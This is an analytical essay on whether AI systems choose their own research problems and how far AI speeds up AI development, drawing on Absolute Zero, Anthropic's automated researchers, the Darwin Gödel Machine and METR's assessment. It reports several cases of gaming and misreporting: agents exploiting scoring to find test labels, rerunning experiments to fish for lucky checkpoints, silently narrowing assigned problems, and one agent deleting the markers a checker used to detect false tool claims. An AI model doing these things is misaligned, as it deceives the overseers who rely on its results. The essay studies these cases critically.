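1. A superhuman AI can do a wide range of tasks at a level that no human can match.
2. Those tasks include discovery, meaning the creation of new knowledge and technology.
3. Human discovery keeps producing things that are new to people and that people can learn from.
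4. An AI that surpasses people at discovery must do so too, which makes it open-ended.
5. Training a model on a fixed collection of data is unlikely to make it open-ended.
6. Superhuman AI therefore needs more than larger models and larger collections of data.

One could reject the second step, because an AI that outperformed every doctor, lawyer and programmer at their existing work would be superhuman in an ordinary sense even if it never discovered anything. Hughes and colleagues could answer that people would still be better at discovery, one of their most important activities, so the AI shouldn't be called superhuman. This is mostly a disagreement about the word "superhuman", and their usage suits anyone who mainly expects superhuman AI to advance science.

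The fourth step has a more serious problem, because an AI can be better than people at discovery without people understanding the results. Suppose an AI designs medicines that work, but no scientist can follow its reasoning or learn to predict its next design. It would be superhuman at designing medicines, but not open-ended for human observers, just as AlphaGo stops being open-ended for an average player.

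Hughes and colleagues accept that a system stops being open-ended for people once they can no longer learn from it. They argue that such a system would also be unsafe, because people couldn't oversee what they didn't understand. That is a good reason to want superhuman AI to be open-ended for people, but it doesn't show that superhuman AI must be. Their definition also allows another AI to be the observer. This makes it easier to defend the claim that superhuman AI must be open-ended, but open-endedness then no longer ensures that people can follow what the system does.

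The word "endlessly" causes another difficulty, because an AI that made a century's worth of discoveries in a year and then ran out of ideas would surely count as superhuman. Using the finite version of the definition avoids this problem, but the argument then shows only that a superhuman AI must stay open-ended for some unspecified length of time.

In the fifth step, Hughes and colleagues claim only that nobody could efficiently gather a sufficient collection of data in advance, not that such a collection is impossible. People rarely record the failed attempts and changes of mind behind a discovery, and a system that makes new discoveries has to test its ideas and respond to the results. The growing use of reinforcement learning fits this view. But when people choose the tasks and the scoring, a model may stop improving once it has mastered those tasks, as AdA began to do.

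The step also covers only training, and a trained model can be part of a larger system. A laboratory could connect a fixed model to instruments, let it run experiments and store the results for later sessions. If this system kept producing new results that scientists could learn from, it would be open-ended even though the model's parameters never changed. The argument therefore supports a conclusion about whole systems, but does not establish whether the model inside has to keep learning.

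## Whether AI systems choose their own problems

A fixed model connected to a laboratory could go on producing new results, but only if it keeps getting questions worth investigating. People usually supply those questions. An agent may still make thousands of smaller decisions while answering a question, and accounts of "autonomous research" often fail to distinguish these decisions from the choice of question.

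### Four kinds of choice

Suppose a company's program uses more memory every night until it crashes, and an engineer asks an agent to find out why. The agent chooses a next step when it opens one log file before another. It chooses a method when it decides to compare this month's version of the program with last month's instead of measuring each part separately. The problem is the memory leak, which the engineer chose over other things that might need attention. The standard of success is what counts as solving it, such as a week without a crash.

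Whether an AI system has chosen a problem or only a method depends on the starting point. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* describes a user who told Claude Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of the user's time a month. The model screened 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment sales staff which park and water projects local governments are planning. It then read public agendas from 201 city and county governments to produce the first issues. The model chose the problem it worked on from then on, but that problem was also a method of making money, as the user had requested. The user chose the larger problem and set the standard of success.

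To judge whether an AI system chooses its own problems, it is useful to ask who chose the project's largest goal. An agent at the top learning tier in *Continual Learning Exam* would choose that goal as well as the smaller ones.

### Exercises that a model writes for itself

Reinforcement learning with automatic checks normally uses questions that people have collected. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) replaces these with questions that one language model both writes and solves.

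Each exercise is built from a program, an input and the output that the program gives for that input. The model sees part of this and has to work out the rest. It may have to predict the output, find an input that would produce a given output, or write a program that fits several pairs of inputs and outputs. A round of training for the first two types goes like this:

1. The model sees some earlier exercises and writes a new program and input, with instructions to make them different.
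2. Python, the programming language, runs the program. The software rejects the exercise if the program crashes, uses a banned package or gives a different output on a second run.
3. The model tries to solve the exercise, and Python checks the answer.
4. Training rewards the model for correct answers and for proposing useful exercises.

For program-writing exercises, the model takes an existing program and invents new inputs and a short description.

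The reward for proposing an exercise depends on s, the share of attempts in which the model solves it:

reward = 1 − s, or 0 if s is 0 or 1

A proposed exercise earns 0.75 if the model solves it in two of eight attempts, and 0.25 if the model solves it in six. An exercise that the model always or never solves earns nothing, because the model has little to learn from it.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues say this reward favours moderately difficult exercises, although 1 − s is largest when the model almost never succeeds. Giving zero for unsolved exercises corrects for that. If the model has a chance p of solving an exercise on each of eight independent attempts, the average reward for proposing it is (1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸.

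| Chance of solving the exercise | Average reward for proposing it |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.47 |
| 26% | 0.65 |
| 50% | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.10 |

The best exercise for the model to propose is one it solves about a quarter of the time. As the model improves, such exercises become easy and earn less reward, so it has to write harder ones. POET similarly kept its walkers learning by discarding obstacle courses that were too easy or too hard.

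The method raised Qwen2.5-7B-Coder's average score on coding benchmarks from 56.6 to 61.6 and its average in mathematics from 23.9 to 39.1, even though every exercise was about code. Its overall average was 1.8 points higher than that of the best comparable model trained on questions people had collected. Larger versions gained more, with increases of 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points for models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. But the advantage over human-collected questions depends on the starting model. Llama 3.1 8B gained only 3.2 points from its own exercises, compared with 4.5 from a method that used human-collected questions.

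People still fixed a great deal. They chose the three types of exercise, the reward, the banned packages and the use of Python as the judge. They excluded programs with random results because these are harder to check. They also started from models that had already trained on enormous amounts of human writing, so the "zero data" in the paper's title means only that nobody supplied a set of training questions. (They did supply one program to begin with, which returned its input unchanged, but the model could have started without it.)

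The model chose individual exercises but could not change the subject. This happened during training, and a released model that had learned this way would still get its tasks from users.

### Agents that choose the method

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) describes a project in which agents had much more freedom over how to solve a problem. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model using only the judgements of a weaker one. Researchers study this because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

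The score was the share of the performance gap that a method recovered:

recovered gap = (S − W) / (C − W)

W is the weak model's score, C is the strong model's score after training on correct answers, and S is the strong model's score after training with the weak model's help. If W is 60, C is 80 and S is 75, the method recovers 15 of the 20 points between W and C, or 75 percent.

Two researchers spent seven days adjusting four earlier methods and recovered 23 percent of the gap. The agents reached 97 percent after five more days. They worked for 800 hours in total, which cost about $18,000. They proposed ideas, ran the experiments and shared results and code on a forum. One of their simpler methods recovered 68 percent by training the strong model first on the half of the examples where the weak model was most confident, and then on all of them.

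The comparison with the researchers was uneven. If the researchers worked eight hours a day, they spent about 112 hours in total. The agents had code for the researchers' methods and could submit as many attempts for scoring as they liked. Wen, Qiu and colleagues acknowledge in the project's technical account, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, that this let the agents tune their methods to the test data.

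The agents developed their methods on data about which chatbot answers people prefer, and the methods had mixed results on new data. The best one recovered 94 percent of the gap in mathematics and 47 percent in coding. Another worked in mathematics but made coding results worse. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the score rose by only half a point, which could have been chance. They suspect that they adapted the method badly. The 97 percent result comes from two small models, and no one has yet shown a clear gain at production scale.

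People chose the problem, the models, the data and the scoring. They also influenced the choice of method by giving each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as changing how much each training example counted. In another run without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the researchers had. Detailed instructions also hurt performance, as agents told to follow a fixed sequence of planning, coding and testing did worse than agents that could run a small experiment before committing to an idea.

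Some agents scored well without solving the problem. In mathematics, one found that the most common answer was usually correct and had the strong model choose it, ignoring the weak model. Others worked out the correct label for a test question by submitting both possible answers and seeing which raised the score. The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks and disqualified the ones they found. The agents had in effect replaced the intended problem with an easier one that was scored the same way.

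Researchers often say that AI models lack "taste", a sense of which ideas are worth pursuing. Wen and colleagues reply that trying many different ideas may make up for this lack. Their results support this for choosing methods, since each training run took less than two hours and software could score it. The argument is harder to apply to choosing problems, because a researcher may need years to find out whether a question was worth asking, and no program can score that in the meantime.

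Agents don't always find a good method, even when they have a clear score to improve. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could invent a better technique for training language models, given 3,000 hours of processor time each. It compared their methods with a technique from a recent human paper that the models had not seen. After an adjustment for slower training, Sol's method achieved 15 percent of the human technique's gain and appeared to copy earlier work. Fable 5's method achieved none of the gain. Both models reran nearly identical experiments so that a lucky result would raise their scores, which Fable 5 described in its reasoning as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

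Newer models that had probably seen the paper in training still failed to match it, so part of the difficulty was carrying out an idea rather than having one. This test used a single human technique and required models to beat a strong existing method. Anthropic's agents had far more room to improve because they started from methods that recovered less than a quarter of the gap.

### Choosing the next step

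Anthropic has also tested models on the smaller decision of what to do next in an investigation a person has already begun. The company's *When AI builds itself* describes a test based on sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers used Claude to study open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. Anthropic picked 129 moments when the researcher took an unhelpful direction and later corrected it. Each model received only the work up to that moment and suggested a next step. Another copy of Claude, which had access to the outcome of the session, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better.

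Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, suggested the preferred step in 51 percent of 129 moments. Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, did so in 64 percent. With a sample of this size, sampling error alone could move either figure by about eight percentage points. The increase is still better evidence than either figure alone, because both models faced the same moments.

Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researcher's decision left room for improvement, so the 64 percent doesn't mean that the model generally had better judgement than the researchers. In a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time.

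If a model beat the researcher at 64 percent of the moments where the researcher had gone off track and at 20 percent of the others, it would win 42 percent overall in an investigation with equal numbers of both. It would win more than half the time only if the researcher had gone off track at over two thirds of the moments. How often researchers go off track in ordinary work is therefore as important as the headline figure.

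Anthropic ran the second set to check whether the judge was biased. The result rules out a judge that always favors a model's suggestion, but not one with a smaller bias. A smaller bias is a reasonable worry, since Hong found that models favored their own output over better human work.

Anthropic argues that everyday research is largely a series of next-step decisions, so a model that makes them well could eventually run an investigation by itself. That may be true once someone has decided what to investigate, as a researcher had in all 129 cases. But a model could choose every step sensibly while working on a question that nobody needed to answer. Anthropic also reports that Claude still falls far short of people in choosing goals, in both engineering and research.

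### Who set the mathematics problems

AI systems solved some very hard mathematical problems in 2026, but these results don't show that the systems choose their own problems. On September 8, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents found it in 88 hours. If all of them worked throughout, that comes to about 880,000 agent-hours, over a thousand times as many as in Anthropic's supervision project.

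The Clay Mathematics Institute, a private foundation, made this one of its seven Millennium Prize problems in 2000. Its official problem statement lists the results that would count as a solution. One is a proof that the equations can break down under a smooth outside force, which is what the agents proved. The institute had therefore set both the problem and the standard of success 26 years earlier.

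People disagree about who chose the method. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI adopted it after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies seeing that work. If Buckmaster is right, people supplied both the problem and the method, and the agents' achievement was carrying out the method.

In October, an unreleased Claude model found a faster algorithm for 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of yes-or-no variables can satisfy a list of conditions that each involve three of them. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that the model found the core of the algorithm with no human input. The algorithm refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which theorists had long assumed that the time needed must grow exponentially with the number of variables. A separate result from OpenAI's AI also refutes it.

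"No human input" describes only the search for the algorithm. The question came from Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who formulated the hypothesis around 1999 in terms that made clear what would disprove it. Even a model that picked 3-SAT from a list of open questions would be choosing among problems that people had already recognised as important.

| Case | Next step | Method | Problem | Standard of success |
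|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | Model | Model | Model, within three types of exercise | People, with Python as the judge |
| Weak-to-strong supervision | Agents | Agents, from vague directions | People | People |
| Next-step test | Model, for one step | Researcher | Researcher | Researcher |
| Navier–Stokes | Agents | Disputed | Clay Mathematics Institute | Clay Mathematics Institute |
| 3-SAT | Model | Model | Complexity theorists | Complexity theorists |

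The mathematics results are strong evidence that AI systems can choose steps and, at least for 3-SAT, methods at the highest level. But with a famous open problem, experts have already agreed that an answer would matter and what it would look like. A conjecture that a model proposed and mathematicians then found worth working on would be better evidence that it can choose problems.

### Choosing a question within a theme

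In a study published in December 2026, agents had more control over their research questions. According to Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work*, 936 agents did research for 12 weeks in laboratories run by people. People selected broad themes, mostly about language models, and the agents chose the hypotheses, experiments and analyses, producing 936 studies. One laboratory started its own journal, where running a study's code caught flaws that an AI reviewer missed when it read only the text.

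In a blind comparison with recent human papers, the agents' studies scored higher for rigour, clarity and detail about how to repeat the work, but lower for novelty and significance. About 89 percent of the human papers introduced a new method, concept or kind of problem, compared with 20 percent of the agents' studies. Without human direction, the agents concentrated on small, freely available models and slight variations of existing benchmarks.

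Experiments that needed little computing power may have been a sensible choice for agents with limited resources, so those limits could explain some of the lack of novelty. But Anthropic's agents also converged on similar ideas when nobody gave them different directions, even though they all had the same access to models and scoring. Giving each agent a vague starting direction was enough to keep their ideas varied.

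Epoch AI's tests of models on its own work suggest a related weakness. The best model in its November 2026 trial, Claude Fable 5.2, met about 82 percent of the standard Epoch expects of its staff, averaged over the tasks, and GPT-6.2 Astra met 65 percent. Hong reports that in research tasks the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings.

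Missing a finding affects the choice of problems because researchers often get their next question from a surprising result. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives an example from the previous month's trial. GPT-6 Astra was running a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so in 22 percent of runs they could not return any answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. If it had been free to choose the next study, it might have tried to explain a weakness that didn't exist.

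Hong and colleagues also found that models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run. Choosing a good problem requires some sense of which questions an experiment could settle, so an agent may list many attractive topics and still choose poorly among them. Epoch's staff graded the work by hand against their own organisation's standards, so another employer might weigh the same mistakes differently.

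Agents can also change a problem that someone else has set. Inc. Russia reports that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave nine AI systems 15 open scientific problems from specialists at US national laboratories. None of the 135 resulting papers met all of the specialists' conditions. In 21 cases, the system narrowed the problem without saying so. For example, a specialist might ask for a method that works for a whole class of materials, and the agent might test one material and write up the result as if it answered the question. The agent has then chosen a new problem without permission, and a reader who sees only the paper may not notice.

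GPT-6 Astra was both the judge in this study and one of the nine systems tested, and it ranked its own papers first. Human scientists always agreed with its verdicts on the direction of the research, but agreed with those on scientific quality only about two thirds of the time. The finding about narrowed problems is therefore easier to trust than the ranking.

### Agents left without a task

The most direct way to find out what an agent would choose to do is to give it no task. Szeider (2025) did this in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, running six models from four companies three times each. The prompt included the line, "You have no external task and can do what you want." Each run had ten cycles. The agent ended each cycle by writing a note to itself, and the harness immediately restarted it with its earlier messages and notes. The agent could save and search memories and message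 a human operator, who normally wrote only in reply. It couldn't run code or act on anything outside the test.

All 18 runs found something to do, and Szeider sorted them into three groups.

| What the agents did | Runs | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Worked on a project over several cycles | 7 | GPT-5 (3), o3 (3), Grok 4 (1) |
| Designed experiments on their own behaviour | 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 (2), Gemini 2.5 Pro (1), Grok 4 (1) |
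| Wrote philosophy about their own nature | 7 | Claude Opus 4.1 (3), Gemini 2.5 Pro (2), Claude Sonnet 4 (1), Grok 4 (1) |

In one project, OpenAI's o3 began by reviewing what it knew about ant colonies. Some algorithms find good routes by imitating the scent trails that ants leave. o3 proposed adding a "negative pheromone" to mark routes to avoid, worked out some of the mathematics and wrote a program to test the idea. It couldn't run the program, so it went through the code step by step in text and identified four bugs.

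In one run, Gemini tried to predict its own behaviour. It wrote that it would begin the next cycle by messaging the operator about predictability. It began by reading its notes instead, so it changed the experiment to predict only the general type of action.

In these runs, the agents chose problems in a sense that the mathematics systems did not. The o3 agent selected ant colonies, decided which weakness in the algorithms to address and made its own plan for testing the answer. The study didn't assess whether these were good problems, and nobody checked whether the ant algorithm was new or worked.

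The prompt also gave the agent more direction than "no task" suggests. It described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and told it to choose what to explore, which is a broad instruction to investigate something. The operator's replies had an influence too. When the Gemini agent asked about its purpose, the operator replied that the aim was to see what emerged when an agent had freedom to investigate, and the agent then chose emergence as its first topic.

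Szeider emphasises how consistent some models were. GPT-5 and o3 always started projects, and Opus 4.1 always turned to philosophy. But each model had only three runs, and most ran at settings that keep randomness very low, which makes similar runs less surprising. Grok 4 was an exception, ending up in all three groups even with its randomness setting at zero. Szeider attributes the patterns to training and does not claim that the models are self-aware.

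The ten cycles in Szeider's study are too few to show whether an agent would keep finding new problems. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, an agent that set its own goals kept generating the same tasks. The models Szeider tested are also more than a year old, and newer ones might choose differently.

Released products rarely give an agent this much freedom. OpenAI's Dots look for work without being asked, but they try to find tasks that would help their user. A Dot that notices an unsent invoice has found a task nobody mentioned, but the goal of getting paid is still the user's.

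## How far AI systems improve AI

Companies that build AI systems also use them to build better ones. In 1964, the computer scientist I. J. Good predicted that the first machine smarter than people would set off an "intelligence explosion" (Toner, Beers and colleagues, *When AI Builds AI*, 2026). This was a thought experiment for decades, but by 2026 there were figures to debate. They cover very different things, from an agent that rewrites its own tools to a model that writes most of a company's code.

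### Four degrees of self-improvement

In the mildest kind of self-improvement, an AI system improves only its current answer. For example, a model checks its own proof, finds a gap and repairs it. The repair doesn't change the system, so it doesn't help the system answer later questions.

An agent can also improve its harness. For example, a coding agent that keeps losing its place in long files might write itself a better editing tool. The process is recursive if the agent then uses that tool to make its next improvement. If it uses the tool only on customers' programs, the agent has still improved, but the tool doesn't help it make further improvements to itself.

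A bigger step is for an AI system to improve the code that trains its successor. People still decide what the successor should be good at, approve the training run and judge the result. This process is also recursive, but it is slow because each new model has to be trained before it can help with the next one.

In a full loop, the AI system does all of this without people.

| What improves | Is it recursive? | What people still supply |
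|---|---|---|
| An answer | No | The question |
| The harness | Yes, if the improved agent makes the next change | The model and the test of success |
| Training code for a successor | Yes, once the successor joins the work | Aims, approval and judgement of results |
| The whole process of building a successor | Yes | Nothing the process depends on |

People apply the term "recursive self-improvement" to different rows, which causes confusion. Anthropic reserves it for the last row, an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and says it has not reached that point. But Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, defined it in a September 2026 essay as AI's "growing ability to build the next generation of AI", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. By Amodei's definition, recursive self-improvement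 has already begun.

Even if each round of improvements to an AI system makes the next one possible, progress doesn't necessarily speed up. Suppose the first round raises the system's score by 10 points, and each later round adds half as much as the one before. The total gain will never pass 20 points. If each round instead added 20 percent more than the last, the tenth round alone would add over 50 points.

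### An agent that rewrites its own code

The best-known experiment with a self-improving harness is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues described in a 2025 paper of that name. The original Gödel machine was a theoretical program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change would help. Such proofs are out of reach for real software, so the newer system makes a change and tests it. It works like this:

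1. An archive starts with one simple coding agent, a language model with tools for running commands and editing files.
2. The software picks a parent from the archive. It favours agents that score well and have few offspring, but every agent has some chance.
3. A language model reads records of the parent's failures and proposes a change. The parent then edits a copy of its own code to make that change.
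4. The new agent attempts tasks from a coding benchmark, a few at first and more if it does well.
5. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

After 80 rounds, the best agents completed far more tasks than the first one. The table gives percentages.

| Benchmark | First agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, repairs to real software | 20.0 | 50.0 |
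| Polyglot, exercises in several programming languages | 14.2 | 30.7 |

The agents had given themselves more precise editing tools, better ways of handling long contexts, and the ability to produce several solutions and compare them. The language model's parameters, the benchmarks, and the rules for picking parents and keeping the archive never changed, so all the gains came from the harness.

A comparison run shows that the process was recursive. Results were worse when the original agent made every change than when improved agents made the later ones. Results were also worse when the software kept building on the latest version instead of returning to the archive. Some of the best agent's ancestors had scored lower than their parents. Similarly, POET's walkers had needed skills from obstacle courses that nobody would have picked in advance.

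The final scores are probably a little too high, because the researchers used the same benchmark to pick the best of many agents and to report the results. But the changes also helped with other language models, so luck can't explain most of the gain.

The method relies on the fact that editing an agent is itself a programming task, so an agent that gets better at the coding benchmark probably gets better at editing itself. An agent that learned to grade essays would have no such advantage. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine in which the agent may also edit the procedure for proposing changes. This makes more of the loop recursive, though the language model's parameters are still fixed. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tried the system on tasks outside coding, such as reviewing research papers and designing rewards for robots.

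One agent in the 2025 experiments also cheated. The researchers had asked the system to reduce how often its agents falsely claimed to have used a tool. The agent removed the markers that the checking software used to detect such claims, and received a perfect score. Agents that can edit their own code may also be able to alter the evidence of whether they have improved.

### Programs that speed up training

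Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, also from 2025, uses a similar cycle. A person supplies a program and a second program that scores it. Gemini models propose edits, the scoring program tests them, and a database keeps promising versions for later rounds. AlphaEvolve can work on almost anything that software can score, including mathematical constructions and scheduling in Google's data centres. Unlike the Darwin Gödel Machine, it doesn't normally rewrite itself.

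AlphaEvolve made an important matrix-multiplication routine in Gemini's training software 23 percent faster on average, which shortened Gemini's training by about 1 percent. A Gemini model thus helped to train later Gemini models, which puts the result in the third row of the table. However, the improvement was small, and each turn of the feedback loop took months.

The gap between 23 percent and 1 percent illustrates Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If a part of the work takes a share f of the total time and becomes s times as fast, then

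overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

The two AlphaEvolve figures imply that the routine took about 5 percent of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have shortened training by only that much.

The same caution applies to a much larger number from Anthropic. Each time the company releases a model, it gives that model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast.

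Anthropic warns against reading the figure of 52 as a speed-up of real training, because it depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. Code that engineers have spent years optimising leaves far less. The comparison between models is more informative, since they all started from the same code. It shows very rapid progress at a task where people set the goal and success is measured by speed. In Owen and Bye's test, models tried to beat a strong training technique that people had developed, and they showed much less ability to come up with new methods.

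### How much of Anthropic's code Claude writes

As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase, according to data the company published in June. Before Claude Code became available in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. Company leaders have given figures of 90 percent or more, but those include scripts and experimental code that never become part of the main products.

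The amount of code per engineer has also grown. It stayed level from 2021 to 2024, and in the second quarter of 2026 it was 8 times as high. Some of this work would not otherwise have happened. In April, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The supervising engineer estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years.

Claude also needs less help. On the most open-ended coding tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer will look like, its success rate rose 50 percentage points in six months, to 76 percent in May. Another copy of Claude judged whether each session had succeeded, so the 76 percent figure depends on that judge's standards.

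The volume of code overstates progress. An AI system may use more lines than a person would for the same task. Engineers may ask for things that weren't worth building when code took more effort to write, and are barely worth building now. Most importantly, writing code is only part of the work. Anthropic acknowledges that the 8-fold figure is almost certainly higher than the real gain in productivity, and reports that human review has become a bottleneck as the volume of code has grown. Claude now also reviews every proposed change. Anthropic ran this review on old code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

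### From lines of code to research

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work out how much more research Anthropic's staff could be doing if they were producing 8 times as much code. The calculation starts with a standard formula from economics, the Cobb–Douglas production function:

Y = C^β × N^(1−β)

Y is research output, C is the amount of code, N is everything else a researcher produces, such as ideas and experimental designs, and β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If code grows by a factor M and everything else stays the same, output grows by

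U = M^β

Kwa assumes that coding took half of researchers' time. With M = 8, U is the square root of 8, or about 2.8. AI probably speeds up routine code more than important code, which lowers U to between 2.3 and 2.7, and Kwa takes about 2.5 as a reasonable central estimate.

The result depends heavily on β, the share of time that coding took, which Kwa chose by asking people what seemed reasonable. The simple formula gives 1.9 if coding took 30 percent of the time and 4.3 if it took 70 percent. The result exceeds 2 only if coding took more than a third of the time.

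Wordier code would also lower the estimate. In an earlier METR experiment, developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. If the figure at Anthropic were 1.83, the middle of that range, the 8-fold increase would shrink to about 4.4-fold, and Kwa's more detailed model would give a gain of roughly 1.8 to 2.1. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more than this. Code per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 8 times in the second quarter of 2026, and AI was already writing most of the code in late 2025.

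A deeper disagreement is about whether more code can make up for a lack of other things, such as ideas. If research needed code and ideas in fixed proportions, researchers who used to spend half their time coding could at most double their output of either, so they would have no reason to write 8 times as much code. Kwa takes the 8-fold rise as evidence against such a strict limit, assuming researchers divide their time sensibly. One reader commented on Kwa's note that AI let their team test more product ideas, but that they found good ones about as often as before. People may also write extra code because it has become easy and fun.

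Kwa presents the assumptions and the conclusion as a personal opinion and notes that others at METR disagree. Kwa also separates the output of researchers from the pace of AI progress, which depends on computing power as well. One proposed formula, from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, is

speed-up in progress = (increase in researchers' output)^0.55 × (increase in computing power)^0.45

With computing power unchanged, a 2.5-fold increase in researchers' output would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. Doubling the pace would take about a 3.5-fold increase. This helps reconcile Kwa's estimate with Anthropic's judgement in April that AI was still well short of doubling the pace of its progress.

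### METR's assessment

METR looked for the speed-up more directly. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, its staff examined internal data at Anthropic and held about 15 interviews. The data included benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and records of how much the company used its own agents. METR published its conclusions on November 5 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

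The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an index, maintained by Epoch AI, that combines scores on many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Taking all the evidence together, METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

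METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If that means 80 percent of the increase from 1 to 1.9 times the earlier pace, progress without the extra help from AI would be about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR also thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

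Anthropic's researchers mostly use AI as an assistant. According to KSL, METR understands that AI can't yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training, though staff described "signs of life" suggesting that it soon might. The pace of work can therefore double while people still direct it throughout. Such a speedup belongs in the same category as writing training code for a successor, and is not a full loop of AI improving AI.

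If AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast, Greenblatt's formula implies that researchers' output rose about 2.7 times, which is roughly comparable to Kwa's estimate of 2.5. The two figures come from different kinds of evidence, but they describe different months and both depend on data from the same company.

### How well the estimate holds up

Outsiders can't check the most important evidence. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of what METR had found most informative. Readers have only METR's word that the missing data supports its conclusions. METR thinks the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal, and says that even the researchers who saw the data are very unsure how to combine it.

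Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish argued that publishing what drives the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would make the risks worse. McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it's hard to tell exactly how much AI is speeding up the research.

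The argument for secrecy is reasonable for details of training methods. It is weaker for summary figures, such as how much of the speed-up came from each stage of the work, because these would help readers judge the conclusion and reveal much less to competitors. METR's independence therefore matters a great deal. It took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of its models, and it needs companies' goodwill to get access again. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

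METR's staff also disagreed among themselves. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the doubling as the judgement of most of those who worked on the assessment.

The index is also limited because it covers tasks with answers that software can check, and Anthropic's models are approaching the top scores on some of its benchmarks. METR's November tests found that models are weaker at work that needs judgement, so they could be improving twice as fast on the index but more slowly at the parts of research that people still do.

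The estimate also depends on which models are included. When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell to 1.4 times, and it ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across other reasonable analyses. METR gives two possible explanations for the drop. One is that the index understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, which would make part of the acceleration a measurement error. Suppose the index rose by 19 points in the past year. That is 1.9 times an earlier rate of 10 points a year, but only 1.4 times a rate of 13.5. The other explanation is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

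The lower figure means that the public data supports "faster than before" much more firmly than "twice as fast". It doesn't refute METR's estimate, which concerns one company, because other developers may have accelerated less.

The weakest evidence comes from staff's own estimates. In informal polls on the company's Slack, employees using the most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as without AI. That was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* In Greenblatt's formula, a 12-fold increase in researchers' output would make progress almost 4 times as fast, above the top of METR's range.

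METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, since people answered with little thought and speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by as much. METR (2026) had raised similar objections in May, when it criticised a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. In METR's 2025 experiment, software developers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had actually made them about 20 percent slower. AI tools have improved greatly since then, but people may be no better at judging their effect. Anthropic itself had discounted a March poll of 130 research staff, in which the median answer was 4 times as much output with AI.

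The case for substantial acceleration still holds despite these objections, because the benchmark trend, the amount of code and the interviews all support it. METR also ruled out the most obvious alternative explanation, faster growth in compute. The exact size of the acceleration and AI's share of it remain uncertain, since nobody has run Anthropic's research without AI for comparison.

### Anthropic's threshold

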